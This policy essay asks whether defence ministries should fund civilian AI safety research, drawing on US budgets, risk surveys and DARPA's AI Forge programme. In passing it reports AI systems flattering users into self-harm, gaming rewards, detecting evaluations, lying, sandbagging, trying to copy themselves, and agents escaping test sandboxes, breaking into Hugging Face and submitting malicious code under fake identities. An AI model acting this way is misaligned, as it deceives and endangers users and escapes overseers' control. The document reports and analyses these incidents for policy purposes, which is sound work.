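# Should Defence Ministries Fund Civilian Technical AI Safety Research?

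## What is being proposed

Defence ministries run their countries' armed forces and also fund research, some of it in their own laboratories and some in universities and companies. The proposal is that they should spend part of their budgets on technical AI safety research, meaning scientific and engineering work to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Civilians would do the work and publish it, and people with no connection to the armed forces could use it.

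Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because its Department of Defense funds such work openly. The department has also been called the Department of War since an executive order of September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 Defense Budget*, 2026). It spends its research money through the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and a group of agencies that serve them all, including the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which backs high-risk projects. Sargent (2018), in *Defense Science and Technology Funding*, calls DARPA the department's lead agency for revolutionary research and puts its share of the department's science and technology money at 21.6% in 2017.

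### The research

Researchers broadly agree on the outer limits of technical AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) drew on more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries. It limits the field to work that makes AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful, and excludes research on policy. It also concentrates on general-purpose AI, such as chatbots that can be used for many tasks. Self-driving cars fall outside its scope, as would target-recognition software in a missile.

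The field began with philosophers' worries about machines too intelligent to control. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned those worries into a list of engineering problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task. Four kinds of work now come up often.

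Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o model began agreeing with people so readily that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. OpenAI had not intended this. An alignment researcher would try to find out why training made the model flatter users, and how to train a model that stays helpful without doing so.

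Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so they cannot tell how it works from its design alone. In the mid-2010s, researchers who inspected language-processing networks by hand found single artificial neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Researchers hope that better versions of the same method will expose a model that deceives its users while giving answers that look fine. Barez and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether present methods are good enough for that.

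Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. A familiar failure is the jailbreak, a prompt worded to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. One large competition produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial AI systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) also counts the search for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model, as robustness research.

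Evaluation means testing what a system can do and what it tends to do. This has become harder because some models now detect when they are being tested. When the testing group Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo could not treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence of alignment.

The balance between these kinds of work has shifted considerably. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while robustness, defence, threat modelling and the control of dangerous capabilities together rose from 18% to 60%. Shares for years with fewer than 50 papers are unstable, so the exact 2020 figures deserve little weight. Still, a ministry that funded "AI safety" in both 2020 and 2025 could have paid for rather different research each time.

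Officials also often speak of "control", though not always in the same sense. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean monitoring a finished system and stepping in when necessary. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide to a research programme, applies the word to any technique for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which includes much of what others call alignment. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

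### What "civilian" means

"Civilian" can describe who does the research, what the research is for, or who may read the results. The three often go together, so people on both sides of the argument switch between them without saying so.

Research can be civilian in one respect but not in another. A professor who tunes a targeting system under contract is a civilian doing military work. If an Army laboratory publishes a general study of how language models fail, any hospital or bank could use it, although its authors work for the armed forces. And a company might study ordinary commercial chatbots for a ministry under an agreement that keeps every finding secret.

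Under the proposal, research is civilian only if it is done by people outside the armed forces and their laboratories, they can publish it, and it is useful beyond military systems. It may also be useful to the military, in which case it is usually called dual-use. Nearly all the research described above would qualify as dual-use, since an army that runs language models faces the same problems with jailbreaks as other users.

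Purpose is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. DARPA describes the work it wants from AI Forge as "foundational, forward-looking research unique to national security needs". Strictly speaking, foundational research is seldom unique to anyone's needs, so an outsider would have to look at the individual projects to see whether they are mainly foundational or mainly specific to national security.

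Some researchers could also be barred from taking part in the work, even if they are free to read the results. UNC Charlotte's *Faculty researchers encouraged to review updated federal research restrictions* explains that from fiscal year 2026 US defence money may not pay for fundamental research that involves collaboration with foreign institutions on a government list of security concerns.

### What falls outside the proposal

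The field closest to civilian AI safety research is military AI assurance, which means testing and certifying that a particular military AI system is fit for its task. Any ministry that fields such systems has to do this, whatever it thinks of AI safety as a science. The two fields overlap in method, since the same test of how a system handles unfamiliar conditions might work for a drone and a chatbot. They can also overlap in funding. For example, the AI Forge forum run by GovSignals lists "AI Assurance" beside interpretability, control and robustness. But assurance produces a judgement about one system, while safety research produces knowledge that other people can apply to theirs.

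Buying AI products is also different from funding safety research. A ministry that pays for a chatbot licence may push the seller towards better safeguards, but it is buying a service, not research. Regulation is even less similar, because it sets rules for developers and is usually handled by another part of government. A country could regulate AI strictly while its defence ministry funded no safety research, or the reverse.

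### The budget categories

The US defence department sorts its research and development money by type of work, using codes that start at 6.1. It calls the first three categories science and technology, and much of the dispute over defence funding concerns them. The sums below are the 2026 totals in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026); the AI examples are invented.

| Code | Name | What the money is for | 2026 total | What an AI project might look like |
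|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Knowledge, with no specific product in mind | $2.40 billion | Finding out how language models represent false statements |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Ways to meet a recognised need, short of developing a system | $7.94 billion | Working out how to detect an AI agent that exceeds its permissions |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for trials | $17.48 billion | Fitting that detector to a prototype command system and testing it |

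Basic research, the category that most resembles the proposal, is the smallest of the three and took a little over 1% of that year's total research and development budget of $210.4 billion. The department's request for 2027 would raise the total to $343.7 billion but cut basic research to $2.14 billion.

Supporters of DARPA's work on alignment have pointed to its 6.1 label, which marks it as basic research. They argue that 6.1 money pays for science without an application, just as a civilian science agency's grants do, so objections to military AI don't apply. The official definition, which Sargent reproduces, partly supports them, since it describes basic research as study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". But it also ties the work to fields "related to long-term national security needs" and names new military capabilities among the things basic research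 may lead to. The label therefore shows that nobody has specified a military product, though some may still hope for one.

It also does not show who does the work. In 2016, universities carried out 48.8% of the department's basic research by value, government laboratories 22.9%, and industry 18.2%.

The funding category affects how freely researchers can publish. A Department of Defense (2008) memorandum treats all work under 6.1 (basic research) grants and contracts as fundamental research, whether a university or a company holds them, along with 6.2 (applied research) work done on a university campus. The department promises not to restrict reporting of this research when it is unclassified, except as the law requires. If national security requires secrecy, classification is the only proper way to impose it. The Code of Federal Regulations makes a narrow exception for 6.2 projects that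 are highly likely to disclose the performance of military systems, or manufacturing techniques, that are unique and critical to defence. The exception applies only if the parties have written the restrictions into the contract or grant.

Under the campus rule, if a university and a non-profit institute each won 6.2 money for the same AI safety study of the same model, only the university's work would count as fundamental research. The institute would have to secure its right to publish through its contract.

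### How the money could travel

The simplest route is a direct grant or contract. Ministry officials choose a topic, invite bids and pay the winners. They can also leave the selection to a contractor. For AICRAFT, a small pilot, DARPA funded the company AE Studio, which invited ideas from alignment researchers and evaluated the proposals itself.

A ministry can also run a programme jointly with a science agency. DARPA, for example, runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of university science, and an AI centre at the government's standards institute. The partners choose the topics together, and each partner's influence depends on terms that outsiders may never see.

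The ministry could instead transfer the money to a civilian body and let it choose which research to fund. Defence officials would then not need to review applications. The obvious candidate is an AI security institute, a government organisation that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, usually under a science or commerce ministry.

The ministry could instead spend the money on its own laboratories. Research done there fails the first condition in the definition of civilian research, because the ministry's own staff carry it out. It still belongs in the comparison, since the laboratories will tell a minister who has decided to spend more on AI safety that they could do the work, and they can handle secret material that most universities cannot.

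### Three invented cases

A simple example of the proposal is a defence grant to a university team that studies how openly downloadable language models represent false statements and may publish whatever it finds. The grant would count whether the ministry paid for it under 6.1 (basic research) or 6.2 (applied research). It would count even if the officials who approved it privately hoped to use the results in military systems, provided that everyone else could use them too.

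If the ministry kept the results secret, the same study, with the same researchers, models and experiments, would fall outside the proposal. The argument for funding civilian safety research is that people outside the ministry benefit too. When a study is published, a developer who has never dealt with the ministry can read it and repair a model, or another team can repeat the experiment and find a mistake. A secret study might still make the ministry's own systems safer, but it would have to be justified as defence research and compete with other defence research on that basis. A short delay in publication would be acceptable, for example if the team found a new jailbreak and held the paper back for a few weeks while developers fixed their models.

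In the third case, a company checks whether the image-recognition software in one missile still works in fog. This is military AI assurance because the finding concerns one weapon, and it would still be so if a professor did the work or the ministry published the report. If researchers later turned the fog test into a general way of measuring how vision systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, and published it, that new project would count as civilian technical AI safety research.

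### Three separate questions

People who argue about defence funding for AI safety research are often answering different questions. One is whether governments should spend more on this research at all, which is separate from whether defence ministries should provide the money. The answer depends on how much harm the research could prevent and whether more money would produce more research.

Another question is whether the defence budget should pay for the research. Someone can believe the research is worth far more than governments now spend on it and still want the money to come from the science budget. The defence budget is large, so even a small share of it attracts people looking for funds. But unless the legislature adds new money for AI safety, whatever the ministry spends on it cannot go to air defence or soldiers' housing.

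The last question is whether the defence ministry should choose the projects. Most of the worries about secrecy and military priorities are about this, and they are much weaker if the ministry provides the money but leaves the choice to others. Someone who wants the defence budget to fund the research but does not trust defence officials to choose it has a reason to prefer the transfer to a civilian institute. Direct grants or a joint programme will appeal more to someone who thinks those officials know things about hostile states and attacks on AI systems that civilian funders do not.

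## Which risks from AI are a matter for defence

A defence ministry's main task is to deter and fight armed attacks, and it is also responsible for what its own forces do. The case for funding AI safety research from its budget depends partly on whether the dangers from AI fall within those responsibilities. Officials often call AI a "national security risk", a term that can mean at least four things.

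| Risk | Who could be harmed | Is there an adversary? | Who would normally respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of the military's own AI | Soldiers, allies, civilians near the fighting | Not necessarily, since a fault is enough | The ministry itself |
| Hostile use of AI | The public, companies, the armed forces | Yes: a state, a criminal or a terrorist group | Police for crime, intelligence and cyber agencies for serious intrusions, the ministry for armed attack |
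| Loss of control of civilian AI systems | Anyone, and in the worst case everyone | No human one | The developer, then civilian regulators and AI security institutes |
| Instability caused by an AI race | People in the racing countries and beyond | There are rivals, but none of them need want the result | Heads of government, diplomats and the ministries |

### The military's own AI

Nobody disputes that a ministry is responsible for the systems it fields. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), Paul Scharre cites the Patriot as evidence that people can lose control of even simple automation.

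Language models can also fail without any action by an enemy. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, a US intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst put this into an ordinary-looking report, and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and called off the boarding. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. If they are right, an invented answer nearly caused an armed confrontation between two nuclear powers.

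The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects for a report published in October 2026. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring theirs after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon, the US defence department, has more than 300 such projects, so ten replies cannot show how common these problems are. But the military is moving fast enough to leave little time to catch mistakes. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US commanders used Anthropic's Claude to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Since January 2026 the department's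 policy has been to adopt the newest models within 30 days of release, and a special board can waive testing requirements that are not in statute.

Most of these risks call for military AI assurance, which is outside the proposal. The proposal does cover research whose results would also work outside the military, such as a reliable way to detect when a model makes up an answer.

### Hostile use

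Hostile use always involves an adversary, but often not one that soldiers would fight. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Police and banks deal with such fraud, and would still do so if the fraudsters used better software.

The National Security Agency, part of the US defence department, has been testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. According to the Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, officials told the New York Times that the agency uses it on American military networks and also to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Any of those countries could do the same to American networks once it had a comparable model, and defending military networks is a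 defence ministry's job.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their three greatest concerns for the next five years, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. This risk gives a ministry a fairly direct reason to fund civilian research, particularly on robustness. A safeguard that stops a model from writing malware works against both spies and fraudsters, so the police would benefit too.

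### The AI race

If two countries each expect the other to field a powerful system first, both have a reason to cut testing short. Either could then suffer a disaster that nobody intended. In a 2019 essay, summarised by CNAS (2019), Scharre argued that the real danger was that the perception of a race would push everyone into deploying unsafe systems, rather than that a country would fall behind.

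Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a broader case the year before in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). Danzig accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but warned that superiority "is not synonymous with security". Deterrence does not prevent accidents. New technology also spreads, often to countries with lower safety standards, and a virus or AI system that escapes from one of them can do harm everywhere. Danzig therefore expected the American security establishment to "lose control of what it creates" a number of times, and thought that keeping a human in the loop would help less and less.

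The essay predates today's language models and covers synthetic biology as well as AI, but its main point still applies because it concerns how armed forces prepare. It argues that they put immense effort into planning for malice and much less into planning for accidents. More recently, in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig criticised the department's rigid internal divisions for giving cyber and AI too little weight.

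The Pentagon's present leaders see the race differently. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Eleven days later the Pentagon's digital chief, Cameron Stanley, rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", MeriTalk reported. Stanley granted that any new technology carries risks, but wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. His objection is a fair reply to anyone who wants America to stop alone, but it does not address Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal at the time that the American and Chinese presidents negotiate a pause together.

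A ministry that takes part in a race shares responsibility for the resulting instability. However, technical research is only a small part of the remedy. Danzig's recommendations included designing systems to fail less badly, but also agreed reporting, joint contingency plans and treaties with opponents. Defence funding for research might even speed up the race.

### Loss of control and the argument from catastrophe

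Loss of control of civilian AI is the hardest of the four risks to classify. Supporters of defence funding can argue that dealing with it is a job for defence ministries, because they protect the population from catastrophic harm and loss of control could cause such harm.

Governments do not put their defence ministries in charge of every threat to the whole population. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and in most countries the health ministry led the response. Soldiers built hospitals and moved vaccines, but in support of civilians. An asteroid could do far more damage than most wars, yet in the United States NASA, the civilian space agency, looks for dangerous ones. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid to show that it could change the asteroid's orbit. Like Covid-19, an asteroid endangers everyone but has no enemy behind it.

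The size of a risk also does not determine whether it is a matter for defence. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord drew up a plan for the UK Parliament that assigned each extreme risk to a department. Ord's rough personal estimates in *Three lines of defence* put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. Although AI had by far the highest odds, Ord assigned it to the business ministry. The Ministry of Defence would be responsible for cyber security and military AI, including keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

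Ord's unit in the health ministry would have worked on biological weapons as well as natural disease, so even the presence of an enemy did not decide which department handled a risk. A department's relevant knowledge and staff seem to matter more. Most of the knowledge about loss of control is in the companies that build the models and the institutes that test them.

Saeri and colleagues' survey leads to the similar conclusion that a ministry can be highly exposed to a danger without being the right body to manage it. The experts surveyed rated national security among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies in general.

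But AI differs from asteroids in ways that help the supporters' case. Defence ministries may add to the risk from AI by buying it and urging companies to build it faster, whereas they do not make asteroid strikes more likely. They also run the same models as everyone else. Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the Pentagon signed agreements in May 2026 with eight technology companies to put their most advanced AI on its classified networks. If one of those models escaped its developer's control, it might be running on the Pentagon's own computers. When an AI agent breaks into a network, the defenders may not know at first whether a state, a criminal or nobody sent it, so military cyber units could be involved from the start.

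A weaker, more defensible premise is that a ministry should help to prevent a catastrophe when it uses the technology concerned, adds to the danger or has means that civilians lack. Defence ministries use AI and add to the risk of losing control of it, and they may also have such means. That would justify a contribution from the defence budget, but not making the ministry responsible for the whole problem.

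### The incidents of 2026

The other premise is that loss of control could cause a catastrophe. No such catastrophe has happened, but in 2026 several AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) took actions nobody had authorised.

In July, agents in an OpenAI test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. They had found no other way to complete their task, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to win approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code.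 In October, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its Claude models, some during ordinary internal use.

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review op-ed about these last two cases, separates events that people tend to lump together as "loss of control". They range from an incorrect recommendation, through an unauthorised action and a failed attempt to intervene, to a system that no one can bring back under control. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship was an incorrect recommendation. The agents took unauthorised action, which is more serious but still far from the worst case. After the institute detected unusual data transfers, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

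The incidents are good evidence that capable models sometimes pursue a task past the limits people have set, without anyone telling them to. This happened even at organisations that study AI safety. The incidents are poor evidence of how often it happens in everyday use, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. We can also learn little from them about whether a future model could resist being shut down. The institute and one software maintainer dealt with the British case without help from the armed forces.

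### How likely a catastrophe is

Danzig thought nobody could reliably estimate the risk of losing control of new technologies. Researchers have asked people for estimates anyway, and campaigners now quote the answers in arguments about military budgets.

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In 2023 it asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes another early source, a 2022 tournament between subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

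Saeri and colleagues collected newer estimates in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute also questioned a panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026, asking for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

| When | Who answered | What they judged | Answer |
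|---|---|---|---|
| June to October 2022 | Superforecasters and AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2.13% for superforecasters, 12% for experts |
| Autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Late 2025 | Experts on a panel of 272 | AI misalignment causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, by 2030 | Mean about 17% on present practice, 9% with cost-effective precautions |
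| May to June 2026 | AI experts | AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |

Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. The 2025 panel gave the highest figure for the shortest period, but its definition of catastrophe covers events as damaging as Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and was far less severe than human extinction. The estimates also depend on assumptions about AI progress. In the 2026 forecasts, the risk was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The slow scenario describes AI as only a capable assistant to human workers, which is already hard to reconcile with agents that break into another company's systems on their own initiative.

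Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk* attributes this high figure largely to self-selection, since people who worry about AI are more likely to attend a talk about it, although the wording also differed slightly. Superforecasters tend towards the other extreme. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a debate between eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk and eleven who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

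Even the format of the answer can change survey estimates of risk. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but 750,000 times lower when they gave odds of "1 in X". The respondents probably had no settled number in mind.

The AI Impacts survey has had critics from the start. Some critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that speculation about extinction distracts people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Researchers still use the survey as the human benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 survey question and compared their answers with those of the researchers surveyed.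 The models learned from what people have written, so their 10% is not an independent check.

Most of these figures cover every way AI might cause a disaster, including deliberate attack. Only the misalignment figure from the 2025 panel comes close to isolating loss of control. A minister therefore cannot use these estimates to determine the size of the risk to within a factor of ten. But the premise is only that loss of control *could* cause a catastrophe, and informed people who disagree about much else mostly put the danger from AI far above Ord's figure for asteroids, which governments already pay to guard against.

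### How officials and experts describe the danger

In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes it, along with Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. The two comparisons suggest different departments, since health ministries are responsible for pandemics and defence ministries for nuclear war.

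Governments increasingly describe AI risks in terms of security. The UK Ministry of Defence promised in its 2022 AI strategy to consider "extreme and even existential risks". In their paper *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues welcomed this promise but said it was unclear how the ministry would identify such risks, and suggested an expert panel. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or free speech. The change brought the institute's work closer to defence, but it stayed under the science ministry.

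Scharre's views show how far opinion in the United States has moved. In a 2019 essay, Scharre said there was no need to fear a robot uprising and that the real threat would come from humans. By 2026, after models had lied, deliberately underperformed and tried to copy themselves in tests, Scharre described AI "scheming" as a new kind of insider threat for armed forces.

A Senate bill of October 2026 uses the same idea. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report worrying behaviour by the model itself once they found it to be material. They would also have to disclose past "unprompted autonomous actions". Banks told Vincent that adversaries were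 trying to steal American technology, while Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without sensible guardrails. The bill thus covers both hostile use and loss of control, and each senator can support it because of a different risk.

Calling an AI model an insider threat has practical advantages, because defence ministries already have staff and procedures for such threats. But the label can also mislead. Investigators look for debts, grievances and contacts with foreign agents, which would not reveal that a model had learned the wrong goal in training. To detect that, they would still need the interpretability and evaluation research that civilians are trying to do.

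Senator Richard Blumenthal said in September 2026 that runaway AI could damage the Pentagon's systems just as it could anyone else's, and that the Pentagon had so far declined responsibility for assessing the risk, Népszava reported. The White House was by then working on the problem with AI companies, partly in secret, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

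### The charge of "safety revisionism"

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to the whole vocabulary. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety engineering methods with vaguer ones under the same names.

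Safety engineering begins with a particular use and a level of risk that society will accept. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the practice to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who wanted democratic institutions to set the limit and technologists only to measure the risk. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system stays within the limit in its intended setting. The strictest of four commonly used safety levels allows a safety function to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

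AI companies also write "safety cases", but some of these aim to show only that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without quantifying the risk. An official who recognises the term may assume that the model has met the standard it usually implies. Khlaaf and Myers West add that general tests of a model's abilities cannot show that it is fit to select targets, just as no aviation authority certifies vehicles in general. They criticise the UK institute's approach for the same reason. Elsewhere, the AI Now Institute goes further and argues for a moratorium on military AI until developers can provide proper assurance.

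Some people in the security establishment agree with much of this. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former AI chief of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says the Pentagon should stop judging models by general "alignment" and approve them for one use at a time, under its existing test standards.

The best reply is that the older methods are necessary but not enough on their own. Whittlestone and colleagues argued in 2022 that existing safety regimes would often be insufficient for modern AI. One reason is the amount of testing required. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 consecutive trials without a failure, all resembling real use. That is feasible for a valve, but a language model does many different tasks and changes with every update, so the trials soon go out of date. Worse,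 if a model recognises tests and behaves well only during them, 30,000 clean results are little evidence of what it will do afterwards. Finding that out requires the kind of research that AI Now regards with suspicion.

The charge is fair where a ministry treats such research as a substitute for testing its own weapons. A grant to a university alignment team would not fill the vacancies in the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI. That office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

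## What defence money already pays for

The US defence department already pays civilians to study how AI systems work and how they fail, although it spends far more on AI in general. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts the agency's investment in AI since 2018 at more than $2 billion. That covers machine learning and symbolic reasoning as well as explanation and assurance. The programmes closest to AI safety research are much smaller, and the newest have not yet produced results.

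### AI Forge

AI Forge began as a single recommendation in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The recommendation, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces, was for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA would work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models.

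The administration presented the research as a way to use more AI in national security, rather than as protection against a catastrophe. It reasoned that a model is hard to use in defence, or anywhere else that lives are at stake, if nobody can predict what it will do.

The law firm Steptoe notes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan. Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris earlier that year that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the administration then renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI. The research continued under other names, so a search of American budgets for "AI safety" would miss some of the work that best fits the term.

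In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas, which DARPA published on 1 June. Universities are to do the research, but DARPA does not mention them among the workshop's participants, so the companies that sell AI and the agencies that buy it apparently chose the questions before the researchers were involved.

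DARPA says private companies neglect these questions because the answers bring no quick profit. The claim is too broad for interpretability, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published research on it. It is more plausible for problems that few paying customers have, such as making an agent keep secrets at different classification levels separate.

Two of the interpretability challenges illustrate the programme's aims. One is to identify which parts of a model cause its decisions, since many current methods show only that some part was active when the model made a decision. Suppose a model reads shipping reports and marks some vessels as suspicious, and researchers find an internal signal that rises whenever it does so. The signal might cause the marking, or it might respond to something else in the same reports, such as the name of a port. To find out, the researchers suppress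 only that signal and run the same reports again. If the model stops marking the ships, the signal was part of the cause. They can also boost the signal on reports about harmless ships and see whether the model starts marking those.

Researchers can already do this in small demonstrations. DARPA wants methods that would let an operator predict a model's behaviour, including under stress and as its internal logic shifts during use. A large model has far too many internal signals for people to test one by one. And when researchers suppress a signal, other parts of the network sometimes compensate, which can make a real cause look unimportant. DARPA also suggests a non-military use, in which scientists could examine models trained on scientific data to extract ideas that people have not yet had.

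The other challenge concerns failures that take a long time to appear in systems whose internals the investigator cannot see. Most organisations that rent a model from its developer are in this position. Suppose an agent that spends three weeks ordering spare parts misreads a smudged invoice at step 12, saves the mistake to its memory, and orders the wrong engine at step 400 as a result. If the owner has kept a full record, an investigator can restore the agent to its state at step 200 and run it several times from there. If it nearly always makes the same error, the cause probably lies before step 200. Repeating the test from the midpoint of the remaining steps halves the search each time, so about nine rounds would narrow 400 steps to one. The investigator can then correct the invoice and check that the error disappears.

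Real failures are often more complicated than this. Two events may cause a failure only in combination, or the agent may have dealt with people and websites that can't be restored to an earlier state. Few owners keep complete records. DARPA therefore wants tools that monitor an agent continuously, keep records others can verify, and produce explanations others can test. A hospital whose agent ordered medicines would need the same tools, so this research could easily count as civilian.

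The remaining interpretability challenges cover automatic explanations, the reasoning of AI agents, and ways to judge scientific work done by AI systems that know more than the people checking it. The control area covers ways to keep AI systems within the limits people set and to correct them when they stray. The robustness area deals with deliberate attacks, such as planting corrupt files in a model's training data.

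### How AI Forge chooses and pays

Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, runs the competition. GovSignals sets out the rules in *About AI Forge*, on the website it operates for the programme. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. Riverside passes the submissions to a governing council, which invites some teams to present their ideas at a "pitch day" and then picks the winners. The winners have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate it to the council.

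GovSignals does not name the council's members, but it lists 13 government sponsors of the programme. Eleven belong to the defence department or the intelligence agencies, including the Army, Cyber Command and Special Operations Command. The other two are NSF and CAISI. If the council has a similar balance, civilian agencies have some say in the joint programme, but defence and intelligence officials have most of the control.

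In June, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) told universities to expect projects worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more, with several awards a year. The first cycle then capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, but computing did not count towards the cap. This helps universities because experiments on the largest models can cost more than the people who run them.

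In October 2026 the defence department announced a research agreement with NSF and $40 million for AI Forge, according to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The department did not say how many years the money would cover or how much of it NSF would pay. If every project received the first-cycle cap, the money would fund 26 projects, which would take a few years at several awards a year. In the same announcement the department promised $200 million for a network of automated laboratories.

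Demand from universities is high. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its June request for information, and by late August GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, from Harvard and MIT to small state universities. But replying takes little effort, and universities do it to keep their options open, so the responses do not show that 130 groups have good ideas about interpretability.

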